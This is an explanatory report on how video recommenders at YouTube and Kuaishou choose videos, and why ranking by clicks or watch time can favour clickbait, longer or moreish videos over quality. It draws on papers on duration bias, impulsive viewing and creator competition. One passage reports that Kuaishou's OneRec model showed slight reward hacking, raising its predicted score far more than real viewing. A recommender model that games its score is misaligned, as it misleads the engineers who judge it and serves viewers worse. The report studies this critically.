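# Video recommendation that maximises engagement without regard to quality

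## How a video platform chooses what to play next

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. On YouTube, it fills the homepage and the "Up Next" list beside a playing video, and chooses what autoplay plays when the video ends. On short-video apps such as TikTok and its Chinese rival Kuaishou, it supplies the whole feed. These systems use what a viewer has done before to predict what the viewer will click, keep watching, like or share. The predictions don't measure whether a video is accurate, delivers what its title promises, or does the viewer any good. A platform that ranks videos by these predictions alone will recommend a worthless or harmful video as readily as a good one, provided people respond to it.

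The usual figure for the share of YouTube viewing that comes from recommendations is 70 percent. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave it at the CES trade fair in January 2018, along with an average mobile session of more than an hour, as Tubefilter reported in *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). CBS News reported "more than 75 percent" from the same event, in *CES: YouTube's AI is the puppetmaster over what you watch*, so the exact number deserves little weight. In 2021 YouTube said, less precisely, that recommendations drive more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. The share also depends on what counts as a recommendation, since the homepage mixes personalised picks with videos from channels the viewer already follows. By May 2026 Mohan, now chief executive, was citing 2 billion viewers a day, according to Alphabet's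 transcript of his talk at a MoffettNathanson conference (2026).

### From billions of videos to a short list

Kuaishou's recommender has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in under half a second, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A model that analyses videos in detail can't get through billions of them that fast, so platforms work in stages. A fast model discards nearly all the videos, and a slower one ranks the rest. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes YouTube's version, and much of the industry still follows the same outline.

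The cheap stage is candidate generation. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary with long quotations, gives the steps. A neural network represents every video as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. It averages the vectors of the videos a person has watched, does the same for the words they have searched for, adds demographic and location data, and turns all this into a single vector *u* for the viewer. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of video *i*, the predicted probability that the viewer watches *i* next is

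P(*i* | *u*) = exp(*v<sub>i</sub>* · *u*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*v<sub>j</sub>* · *u*)

where the sum runs over the whole catalogue. That sum is the same for every video, so the likeliest videos are simply the ones with the largest product *v<sub>i</sub>* · *u*, and a nearest-neighbour search can fetch a few hundred of them without scoring the rest. The engineers trained the network on what people in fact watched next. This worked better than hiding a random video from someone's history and having the network guess it, because viewing has an order: people tend to start a series at the first episode.

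A second network, the ranker, then scores the remaining videos, and the platform shows those with the highest scores. Because the ranker has hundreds of videos to score instead of millions, it can use hundreds of features for each. The most useful features describe the viewer's past interactions with that video and similar ones. The ranker cannot promote a video that the first stage left out. By 2016 the score was a prediction of minutes watched instead of clicks. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker with several competing objectives, whose predictions the platform must combine into one score before sorting the videos.

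The number of videos the viewer sees from the list depends on the screen. A homepage shows a dozen or so suggestions and lets the viewer pick one. Autoplay plays the top one. In a short-video feed, the next clip starts automatically, and the viewer chooses whether to stay or swipe.

In this report, an *impression* is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to one viewer, and the *click-through rate* is clicks divided by impressions. *Engagement* is recorded behaviour of any kind, including clicks, minutes watched, likes, comments and shares. (In its 2021 fact sheet, YouTube uses the word more narrowly, for average view duration, and counts clicks under "appeal" and likes and surveys under "satisfaction".) The *objective* is the quantity that engineers build a recommender to maximise. *Quality* is whether a video is accurate, delivers what its title promises, and benefits or at least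 does not harm the viewer and others, none of which engagement measures.

A platform cannot measure quality directly, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016, in a line quoted by The Morning Paper, that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". The company has since added viewer surveys to the same underlying system and lowers the scores of some videos that come close to breaking its rules, so it no longer ranks purely by engagement.

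### Testing a change on live viewers

Engineers can test a new ranker on old logs, but the logs record only how people responded to the old ranker's suggestions. Engineers therefore decide whether to launch the new ranker by running a randomised experiment, or A/B test. They give it to a small random share of users while the others keep the old one, and after a week or more they compare the two groups on a chosen metric. Because users were assigned at random, a difference larger than sampling noise is due to the new ranker.

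With hundreds of millions of users, a platform can run tests with so little noise that they detect very small changes. Kuaishou tested its new OneRec system on 5 percent of traffic for one week, and the company counts a gain of 0.1 percent in time spent in the app as significant. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported a gain of 0.09 percent across YouTube (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.11) from a better representation of video content in one ranker. They call shifts of this size substantial at the site's scale.

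The metric in such a test acts as a second objective. If a team tries fifty changes in a year and launches the ten that raise app time, it is optimising for app time, though more slowly than by training a network and with people making the selection. Over the years the system will drift towards whatever raises the test metric, regardless of the ranker's own formula. The team would have no reason to launch a change that made recommendations more accurate but left app time flat.

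Kuaishou's results show how much can hang on the choice. In the first version of the test, the new model alone changed app time on the main app by +0.01 percent and watch time by +0.07 percent, while likes fell by 2.00 percent, follows by 2.88 and comments by 1.56. The OneRec team concluded that the model had matched the existing system. Had likes been the primary metric, it would have lost. (A second version, in which another model chose among the outputs, raised all of these numbers.)

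The same team also found that, without extra filtering, the new system showed people noticeably more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that repackage other people's clips, even as the business metrics improved. The engineers responded by scaling down the reward for such videos whenever their share passed a set limit. Exposure fell by 9.59 percent, while watch time and app time held steady. Someone had to look beyond app time, the test metric, to find the problem, because it didn't show up there.

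Which of two recommendation models is better can depend on how engagement is measured. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) compares a new candidate generator at YouTube with the best one already in production. On long videos, the new model's click-through rate was 42 percent higher, but viewers watched 28 percent fewer minutes per view. Together, these results put minutes watched per impression about 2 percent higher, which is nearly a tie. Viewers also watched a larger fraction of each video, which suggests that the new model was picking shorter ones.

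YouTube's published test metrics have changed over the decade. In 2016 the deciding metric was watch time, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017). Li and colleagues use "Online Satisfied Engagement", a proprietary composite of watch time and positive interactions such as likes and saves. Mohan told investors in May 2026 that the system considers long-term satisfaction as well as near-term watch time. That may well be true, and one research paper need not report every metric used in a launch decision. Still, likes and saves are forms of engagement, and outsiders cannot tell how much watch time a like is worth in the composite.

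### What has changed since 2016

The older design gives each video an arbitrary identifier and a vector that the model must learn from viewing data. A new upload has no such data. The newer designs replace the identifier with a *semantic ID*, a short code derived mostly from the video's content. One network condenses the pictures, sound and text of a video into a vector. A second step finds the closest entry in a codebook, records its number, subtracts that entry from the vector, and repeats the process on the remainder with the next codebook. In PLUM, the first codebook has 2,048 entries and each later one has half as many as the one before. The code runs from coarse to fine, so two jazz videos may share their first number and differ in the third.

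Once videos have codes of this kind, a model can write recommendations much as a language model writes words. It reads the viewer's history as a sequence of codes and produces the code of the next video one number at a time. It keeps the most probable partial codes at each step, and the system then looks up the videos that match the finished codes. PLUM does this with a version of Google's Gemini language model, over a catalogue of billions of videos. After fine-tuning, more than 95 percent of the codes it writes match a video.

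What the model learns to write depends on its training loss:

L = − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *r*(user, clicked video) · log P(*s<sub>t</sub>* | context, history, *s*<sub>1</sub> … *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th number in the code of a video that the user clicked, and *r* is the reward for that click, which He and colleagues describe as handcrafted. To save computation, they sample training examples in proportion to *r* and then weight them equally, which has much the same effect. The model learns to reproduce past clicks, especially those with a high *r*. People at YouTube wrote *r*, and it is the only factor that reflects any judgement about which clicks were worth having.

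PLUM replaces only part of the first stage. Its suggestions join a pool that separate models still filter and rank. Most generative work is at this first stage, according to *SSRLive* (2026), a paper on recommending live streams. Semantic IDs have spread further than generation has. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists conventional rankers at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that take them as inputs.

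Kuaishou has gone furthest in removing the stages. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole sequence with a single generative model and reported 1.6 percent more watch time. By June 2025 OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes the software that now runs Kuaishou's generative models. By then the software had been in production for more than nine months, across search, advertising and recommendation, in applications with an average of 400 million daily users.

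A single model needs a single target, but the OneRec team writes that Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals and that a "good" recommendation is not well defined. The team therefore trains a network on clicks, long views, likes and other responses together to give each video one number for each user, called a "P-Score". OneRec first learns to imitate what the old system showed people, then uses reinforcement learning, generating recommendations and adjusting itself towards those with a higher P-Score. When the team trained the model on its own latest output instead of an earlier version's, the predicted rate of viewing rose by 5.61 percent, but in live use watch time rose by only 0.79 percent and app time by 0.04 percent. The team attributed the shortfall to slight "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure.

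The newer architecture has changed how platforms find videos much more than what they are trying to find. PLUM's reward and OneRec's P-Score both start from records of how viewers responded.

### Four videos

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranker's objective matters. Suppose candidate generation has selected four videos for one viewer, and the ranker has to put them in order.

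| Video | Click probability | Minutes watched if clicked | Share of watchers rating it 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Match highlights, falsely labelled | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B. Real match highlights | 0.08 | 6 | 0.70 |
| C. Long conspiracy documentary | 0.05 | 22 | 0.60 |
| D. Tutorial | 0.06 | 9 | 0.90 |

The first column is the chance that one impression leads to a click. The minutes are averaged over people who clicked, and the ratings are the scores, from one to five stars, that those people would give in a survey. Video A promises footage that it does not contain, so many people click and most of them leave within half a minute. Few people click on C, but those who do stay for 22 minutes on average, and most of them are pleased with it. The columns do not measure whether C's claims are true, so the platform would need another source of information to find out.

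## What ranking by clicks and by watch time rewards

Ranking by predicted clicks puts the four videos in the order A, B, D, C. The falsely labelled highlights come first because one impression in five leads to a click. Viewers on the homepage see only the title and thumbnail before they click, so a click reflects how attractive those are. Nothing that happens after the click changes the score, even if the viewer discovers that the label was false.

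A more accurate click model makes this worse. Suppose a crude model gives both match videos a click probability of 0.14. It will put A above B about half the time. A model that has learned the true figures, 0.20 and 0.08, will put A first every time. It has learned which titles and pictures people click on, including those that make false promises. Engineers who judged the new model by click-through rate would see a clear gain and launch it.

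YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the site's recommender, illustrated the problem with a viewer in 2011 looking for highlights of that year's Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking, and so on until the real footage turns up. A viewer who opens four of these videos before reaching the footage produces five clicks, whereas a good first suggestion would have produced one, so a system that counts clicks rates the more frustrating search as more successful.

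The "reply girls" of early 2012 made money from the same weakness. YouTube then let users post a video as a formal response to another video, and it showed these responses prominently among the suggestions beside the original. Alejandra Gaitan, who posted as "thereplygirl", uploaded short, rambling replies to popular videos, with titles beginning "Re:" and thumbnails that showed her cleavage. Others copied the format. Many people clicked, and many of them then pressed "dislike". The system counted dislikes as engagement, so they pushed the videos higher. Press reports put Gaitan's earnings at around a hundred dollars for a typical video and close to a thousand for the most popular. Other users posted videos protesting that the replies crowded out original work.

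The episode doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by clicks, because the reply girls also benefited from the special treatment of responses. But that treatment only put the thumbnail in front of people, and clicks kept it there and brought in the money. YouTube has since changed how it interprets dislikes. Todd Beaupré, who works on the company's recommendations, told Digiday that they are a sign of a bad experience.

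### The change to watch time in 2012

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a blog post of 12 March, announced that time watched would become the leading signal from the following week, although clicks would still count. The post compared the old method to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Gaitan said the change could "kill almost every reply channel". Later that year YouTube began adjusting its search results in the same way and described the early effect as "less clicking, more watching".

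Views fell by 20 percent at once, according to Goodrow. The company accepted the loss because it believed the remaining views were worth more to viewers. It also said that total viewing time rose immediately, though it gave no figure. Views may have fallen because many of the old ones were wasted clicks like those of the tennis fan, or because the new system steered people from several short videos to one long one. Both results are consistent with either explanation, and probably both explanations are partly true.

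In another 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said that people were watching more than 4 billion hours a month on the site, but that the average household still watched several hours of television a day. YouTube would have to grow a lot to become "the most important media in more people's lives". It would therefore suggest videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, counting both the next video and those that followed. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and added that it meant more revenue for creators. The post did not test whether people who watched for longer were happier.

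Goodrow later defended that step with the tennis example. He wrote that if the fan watches 20 minutes of highlights and only a few seconds of match analysis, it is safe to assume that the highlights were more valuable to them. That seems right for someone choosing between two videos about the same match. It is much less obvious when one video lasts seven minutes and the other an hour, or when the viewer had meant to stop watching and go to bed.

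### How a click model learns to predict minutes

The ranker that YouTube's engineers described in 2016 predicted *expected watch time*, the average number of minutes watched per impression, counting an impression without a click as zero. This is a narrower target than the whole viewing session. Video B's expected watch time is 0.08 × 6 = 0.48 minutes.

Directly predicting minutes watched is awkward because nearly all the training examples are zeros. Covington, Adams and Sargin kept a model that predicts clicks and used weighted logistic regression to change how much each example counts.

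Suppose the training data contain *N* impressions that look identical to the model, and *k* of them led to clicks. The model must give them all the same click probability *p*. Ordinary logistic regression counts every impression once. The YouTube engineers counted an unclicked impression once and a clicked impression as many times as the minutes the person watched. If *M* is the total number of minutes watched, training picks the *p* that minimises

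L(*p*) = − *M* log *p* − (*N* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *M* / (*N* − *k*)

The left-hand side is the odds of a click, as the weighted model sees them. So the odds equal total minutes divided by the number of impressions without a click. Expected watch time is *M*/*N*, the same minutes divided by all impressions, which means that

odds = (*M* / *N*) × 1 / (1 − *k*/*N*)

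When clicks are rare, *k*/*N* is close to zero and the odds are close to expected watch time. YouTube's ranker takes the exponential of its raw output, which gives the odds, and sorts the videos by the result. A normal click model would convert its raw output into a probability instead.

Video B gets 80 clicks and 480 minutes of watch time from 1,000 impressions, leaving 920 impressions without a click. The odds are 480/920 = 0.52, compared with a true value of 480/1,000 = 0.48 minutes per impression. The same calculation for the other three videos gives this table.

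| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes watched | Learned odds | True expected watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Long conspiracy documentary | 50 | 1,100 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| D. Tutorial | 60 | 540 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| B. Real match highlights | 80 | 480 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| A. Match highlights, falsely labelled | 200 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The odds are always higher than the true value, and the error grows with the click-through rate, from about 5 percent for C to 25 percent for A. The method therefore slightly favours videos that attract many clicks. This doesn't change the order here, but it could if two videos had similar true values. A video with a true value of 0.50 minutes and a click-through rate of 5 percent would score 0.53. It would rank below a video with a true value of 0.46 minutes and a click-through rate of 20 percent, which would score 0.58.

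The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the derivation and checks it on simulated data. With 100,000 impressions and one click per thousand, the learned odds were within about 0.1 percent of the true average watch time per impression. When half the impressions led to clicks, the odds were 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3, as the formula predicts.

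This makes the method a poor fit for a full-screen feed, where every video starts automatically and there are no unclicked impressions. Short-video platforms have adapted it by replacing the click with a rarer event, such as watching past a set threshold. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes training on clicks weighted by viewing time as still common practice. The paper proposes replacing this method with a statistical model built for data with many exact zeros, and its stated goal is to raise revenue through viewing time.

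### What watch time fixed

Under the new objective, A drops from first place to last. This is an improvement, and the engineers had it in mind. In a passage that The Morning Paper quotes, they warned that ranking by clicks tends to favour "deceptive videos" that people abandon partway through. A thumbnail can get people to click on an unrelated video, but it can't keep them watching. Watch time is also more practical to use than likes and comments, because every view has a watch time, while most viewers never leave a like or comment.

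Ranking by watch time only partly protects against misleading thumbnails. Expected watch time is the click probability multiplied by the minutes watched, so a misleading thumbnail that doubles the clicks still doubles the score if people stay as long as before. A ranks below B only because most people see through it within half a minute. If they watched A for 2.4 minutes, its score would equal B's. If they waited three minutes for footage that never comes, A would score 0.60, more than both B and the tutorial. Creators can therefore avoid the penalty by making the deception take longer to notice.

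The same change moved C, the conspiracy documentary, from last place to first, whether or not its claims are true. C also has an advantage over B that doesn't depend on which video people enjoy more. At its click-through rate, B would need to hold each viewer for almost 14 minutes to match C. If the highlights last only seven minutes, B can't do that however good it is.

### Longer videos

The obvious remedy, ranking by the fraction of each video that people watch, favours very short videos. Suppose B lasts 7 minutes and C lasts 55. Viewers who click watch 86 percent of B and 40 percent of C, so B ranks higher. A ten-second clip would rank above both, since hardly anyone leaves before it ends.

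*Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, a 2023 workshop paper by Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra, tested simple definitions of a successful view on data from a short-video app with 200 million users. The data covered a week of viewing by 41 million people and about 14.5 million videos in Hindi. When a successful view required 20 seconds of watching, long videos passed far more often than short ones. When it required watching half the video, short videos passed more often. Neither pattern is much evidence of what people like. Labels that compared a view with other views of similarly long videos correlated more closely with whether users came back, though still weakly, at about 0.12 after seven days.

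Engineers call the distortion *duration bias*. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) studied it at Kuaishou, using more than 20 billion data points, in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. They found that watch time rose with the length of the video. Over 11 months, the app's impressions also shifted steadily towards longer videos, and they attribute this shift to the goal of maximising watch time. They had no comparison group, so a change in what creators were uploading might account for some of it. Their explanation is still plausible, and the weighted training described above would strengthen the effect. A long video tends to collect more minutes per view, so its views carry more weight in training. The platform then recommends more long videos, which produce more data about long videos.

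The correction sorts the training data into groups of videos of similar length and replaces the seconds watched with a percentile within each group. A 20-second view might be longer than 70 percent of the views of half-minute clips but only 30 percent of the views of five-minute ones, so its label would be 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. A single model learns to predict these labels for all lengths. Using more groups improved results at first, then worsened them because each group had less data. To rank a new video, the system predicts its percentile and converts it to seconds using the video's own length group.

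If the model predicts the 70th percentile for both a half-minute clip and a five-minute video, the longer one still gets the higher score, because its 70th percentile corresponds to more seconds. Zhan and colleagues intended this because they regard the extra time people spend on longer videos as a natural effect that a forecast of watch time should include. They wanted to remove only the distortion in the selection of videos that the system shows and learns from. The method improved the forecast of watch time but kept watch time as the goal. Kuaishou launched it throughout its app and reported that it increased viewing.

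Percentile labels also did well in a later test at Kuaishou. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023) describes a five-day live comparison on two of the company's channels, in which the engineers again judged a correction to watch time by whether it increased watch time. A label that ranked each view against others, after adjusting for video length, beat both the weighted regression and the method of Zhan and colleagues. Adding more labels based on viewing time raised both total watch time and use of the app.

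YouTube has recently gone further in removing the effect of length from ranking on Shorts, its short-video feed. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, split the prediction into two parts. The first predicts as much as it can from only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the context of the session. The second predicts the remainder, and is the only part used in the ranking score. Unlike the Kuaishou method, this one doesn't add the effect of length back at the end. Predicted watch time still rises with length, but the part of the ranking score that reflects viewing stays roughly flat.

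They also separate how much someone watched from whether the reaction was good or bad. If three people finish a video, and one scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike", all three views count the same by watch time alone. In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment on Shorts by 2.67 percent. The paper doesn't disclose how the company calculates that measure, so it is hard to say what the gain means for a viewer. The model replaced only a preliminary scoring stage. Duration bias is still a problem elsewhere. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (August 2026) lists it among the difficulties that short-video platforms face and calls watch-time prediction "production-critical" for them.

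A view that runs to the end raises a different problem. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, a 2024 paper, noticed that the percentile method treats all completed views as signs of equally strong interest. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people who had finished a longer video were more likely to like or forward it than people who had finished a short one. Zhao and colleagues explain this by supposing that a viewer has some amount of time *w*<sup>c</sup> that they would spend on a video if it were long enough. What the platform records is

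*w* = min(*w*<sup>c</sup>, *d*)

where *d* is the video's length. Two people who each watch all 30 seconds of a clip look the same in the logs, even if one had seen enough and the other wanted several minutes more. The shorter the clip, the more of this difference the logs lose. The idea also fits the finding that people replay short videos more often than long ones.

Zhao and colleagues borrow from economics to turn *w*<sup>c</sup> into a measure of interest. They assume that a person keeps watching as long as the benefit of another second outweighs the drawbacks, and stops when the two are equal. On that assumption, people stop when they have got the most benefit from the video. This is doubtful, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos when they would be better off stopping.

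### Viewing that is hard to stop

Goodrow had the same doubts about his own viewing. He wrote in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", and admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. By then YouTube had been adding other signals for some years. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by surveys.

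Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this experience into a mathematical model. They start with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, a refill might have been welcome. A platform that tracks only what people consume faces the same problem as the host. In the model, the platform aims only to make its users better off, not to make money, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

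The model divides the viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the video just watched appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may take over. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the viewer really wants.

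Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the viewer could do in the time one video takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

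The session begins with a stretch in which the reflective self is getting something out of it. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Once the reflective self has had enough, the viewer would like to leave but keeps watching for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. If *T* is the number of videos watched and *S* is the net benefit, then

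E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

When the second expression would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both *T* and *S* are zero.

Longer sessions can therefore come from a higher *q*, which is good for the viewer, or from a higher *p*, which by itself is bad. As an invented example, let *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Videos on offer | *p* | *q* | Videos watched per session | Net benefit |
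|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the rows have sessions of nine videos, but in one the viewer is almost twice as well off as at the start, and in the other the viewer has lost 40 percent of the benefit. The platform records *T* but not *S*, so it can't tell these cases apart by session length. Either change would pass an A/B test on session length. The change in the fourth row would pass even more easily, although the visit is hardly worth making by then.

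In the last row the viewer quits. Every earlier change made sessions longer, so the platform sees the viewer use the app more than ever and then suddenly delete it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the viewer with a net benefit of exactly zero. In the example, this happens when *p* is about 0.91 and the viewer watches 15 videos.

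A platform can't change one quantity at a time with real videos, and a video that is hard to stop may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 3 + *p*. The benefit then rises to a peak of 11.5, when *p* is about 0.55 and the viewer watches just over six videos. Past that point, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when the viewer watches nearly 20. Making videos somewhat harder to stop can therefore help the viewer. The problem is maximising session length without knowing where the benefit peaks.

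The general result covers any set of videos the platform might choose from. If the choice that maximises viewing is worse for the viewer than the best one available, its videos are more moreish than those in the best choice, or they hold the viewer's interest for longer while giving less value each, or both. The second can happen even when the viewer has no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If *p* stays at zero while *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and *v* falls from 3 to 1.8, the viewer watches ten videos instead of five and gets a benefit of 8 instead of 10.

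Maximising viewing can still give viewers almost the greatest possible benefit if none of the videos is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. A site full of lectures could meet these conditions. This is a more careful version of YouTube's 2012 argument that people who watch more are happier, but watch time can't show whether the conditions hold.

The design of the screen also affects how much people watch. Autoplay raises *p*, because the next video starts before the reflective self can step in. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the platform can infer that gossip is more moreish. A reminder to take a break has the opposite effect. People who were only hooked will tend to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. A row of thumbnails gives the viewer a better choice, but each extra thumbnail is another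 chance to tempt the impulsive self. The number of thumbnails that produces the most viewing is often higher than the number that is best for the viewer, although the paper also constructs a case where the reverse is true.

This argument is theoretical. The paper doesn't estimate *p* or *q* for YouTube or any other platform, so it doesn't show how much of today's viewing people would rather have avoided. It cites experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy and in some cases happier, but those concern social media in general. The model also assumes that viewers can judge roughly what a visit will be worth to them. Someone could also object to treating the reflective self's judgment as final, since an idle evening of videos may be a good way to spend time, even for a person who says afterwards that they should have gone for a run. I still find it hard to dispute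 the narrower claim that a longer session is ambiguous evidence and that collecting more session lengths doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

This model also includes only the benefit to the viewer. A person who spends 22 minutes on the conspiracy documentary, and still thinks the next morning that it was time well spent, raises both *T* and *S*. Neither number changes if the documentary has persuaded them to refuse a vaccine or harass a stranger.

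## How creators change their videos to suit the objective

The four videos in the running example stay the same however the platform ranks them, but real creators react to the ranking. YouTube shows them how each upload performs, including when viewers leave, and they can use this to plan the next one. Whoever made the falsely labelled match highlights would see how soon people give up, and could design the next video so that viewers take longer to notice the label is false. If that video then outranked the real highlights, the creator of the real highlights would have a reason to try a misleading thumbnail too. The reply girls of 2012 multiplied through the same kind of imitation.

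A/B tests miss most of these changes. If a platform tries a new ranker on 5 percent of viewers for a week, creators still get nearly all their views from the old ranker and have little reason to change their videos. The test therefore measures how the new ranker performs on videos made for the old one. Creators adapt only after the launch, when there is no longer a comparison group.

### A game between creators

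Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analysed this response as a game. Creators can put effort into *gaming*, which raises engagement but makes the video worse for the viewer, or into quality, which raises engagement and makes the video better for the viewer. (This is a narrow sense of quality, since it leaves out any effect on other people.) The game has four stages:

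1. Each creator makes one video, choosing an amount of quality *q* and an amount of gaming *g*. They all choose at the same time, and they pay the cost whether or not anyone watches.
2. A random viewer arrives. Viewers may differ in how much gaming they will tolerate.
3. The platform rules out any video that this viewer would be better off not watching. It recommends the most engaging of the rest, breaking ties at random.
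4. The viewer watches if the video is at least as good as doing something else.

A creator whose video the platform recommends wins a fixed prize. This model is closely related to the model of the impulsive viewer, although *q* no longer stands for a probability. Immorlica and colleagues show that moreishness can correspond to gaming, and the length of time a viewer stays interested can correspond to quality.

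Suppose that

engagement = *q* + *g*

viewer's benefit = *q* − *g* + 1

creator's cost = *q* + 0.1*g*

The 1 in the second line means that a video made with no effort at all is still slightly better than the viewer's alternative. Gaming costs a tenth as much as quality and adds just as much engagement. Here are two ways to reach an engagement of 5:

| | *q* | *g* | Creator's cost | Viewer's benefit |
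|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Cheapest acceptable mix | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 0 |

An engagement ranker scores these videos equally, but the second costs less than half as much to make. The only limit on gaming is that the viewer will leave if the video isn't worth watching. A creator could save a little more with *q* = 1.9 and *g* = 3.1, but the viewer's benefit would then be −0.2, and the viewer would do something else.

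Now suppose two creators compete for a prize worth 10. (The paper sets the prize at 1, which would be too small to cover the costs in this example.) In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own plan. Each picks at random from a range of videos, because a creator with a predictable plan would lose to a rival who offered slightly more engagement. The range runs from no effort up to a video with *q* = 9 and *g* = 10, which costs as much as the prize is worth. A video with an engagement of 5 wins 23 percent of the time, so it earns 2.3 on average, which equals its cost.

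The paper's formulas give the following averages for the video the viewer watches, with the same two creators under each of three kinds of ranking.

| The platform ranks by | Quality | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Quality | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Creators make much higher-quality videos under engagement ranking than under random choice, but the viewer gains nothing because creators also add gaming until the benefit is gone. Under random choice, effort doesn't improve a creator's chance of being recommended, so creators make none, and the viewer keeps the small benefit of a video made without effort. Quality ranking is best for the viewer, but a platform can't simply adopt it because it doesn't observe quality (*q*).

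### What the results depend on

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in a more general version of this example, engagement ranking leaves viewers worse off than random choice whenever all viewers tolerate gaming equally and an effortless video is better than nothing. If an effortless video is no better than nothing, both methods give viewers zero benefit. When viewers differ in tolerance, either method can leave them better off. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence for recommending videos at random, but better evidence that competition for engagement can use up whatever benefit it creates.

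The more heavily a video is gamed, the higher its quality, because a creator who adds gaming must also add quality or the viewer will leave. This holds when viewers are alike and gaming takes effort or money. If some viewers tolerate more gaming than others, it holds among videos aimed at the same group of viewers but not necessarily across the whole catalogue.

To test this prediction, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured gaming by the anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of "favorites". The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation was not significant for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. A favorite is itself a form of engagement, so the result may show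 only that angry tweets attract more reactions. Many other emotions, including positive ones, were also associated with more favorites, which supports this explanation. The data are consistent with the theory but give it little support.

Surprisingly, making gaming more expensive can lower quality. In the example, the video the viewer watches has an average quality of 6.7 if gaming is free, 6.0 if a unit of gaming costs 0.1, and 4.1 if it costs 0.5. Even at 0.5, creators keep using gaming because it is a cheaper way to raise engagement than quality alone. Each extra unit of gaming needs an extra unit of quality to keep the viewer, and together they add 2 to engagement at a cost of 1.5. Adding 2 through quality alone would cost 2. But the prize limits what a creator will spend, so spending on gaming leaves less for quality.

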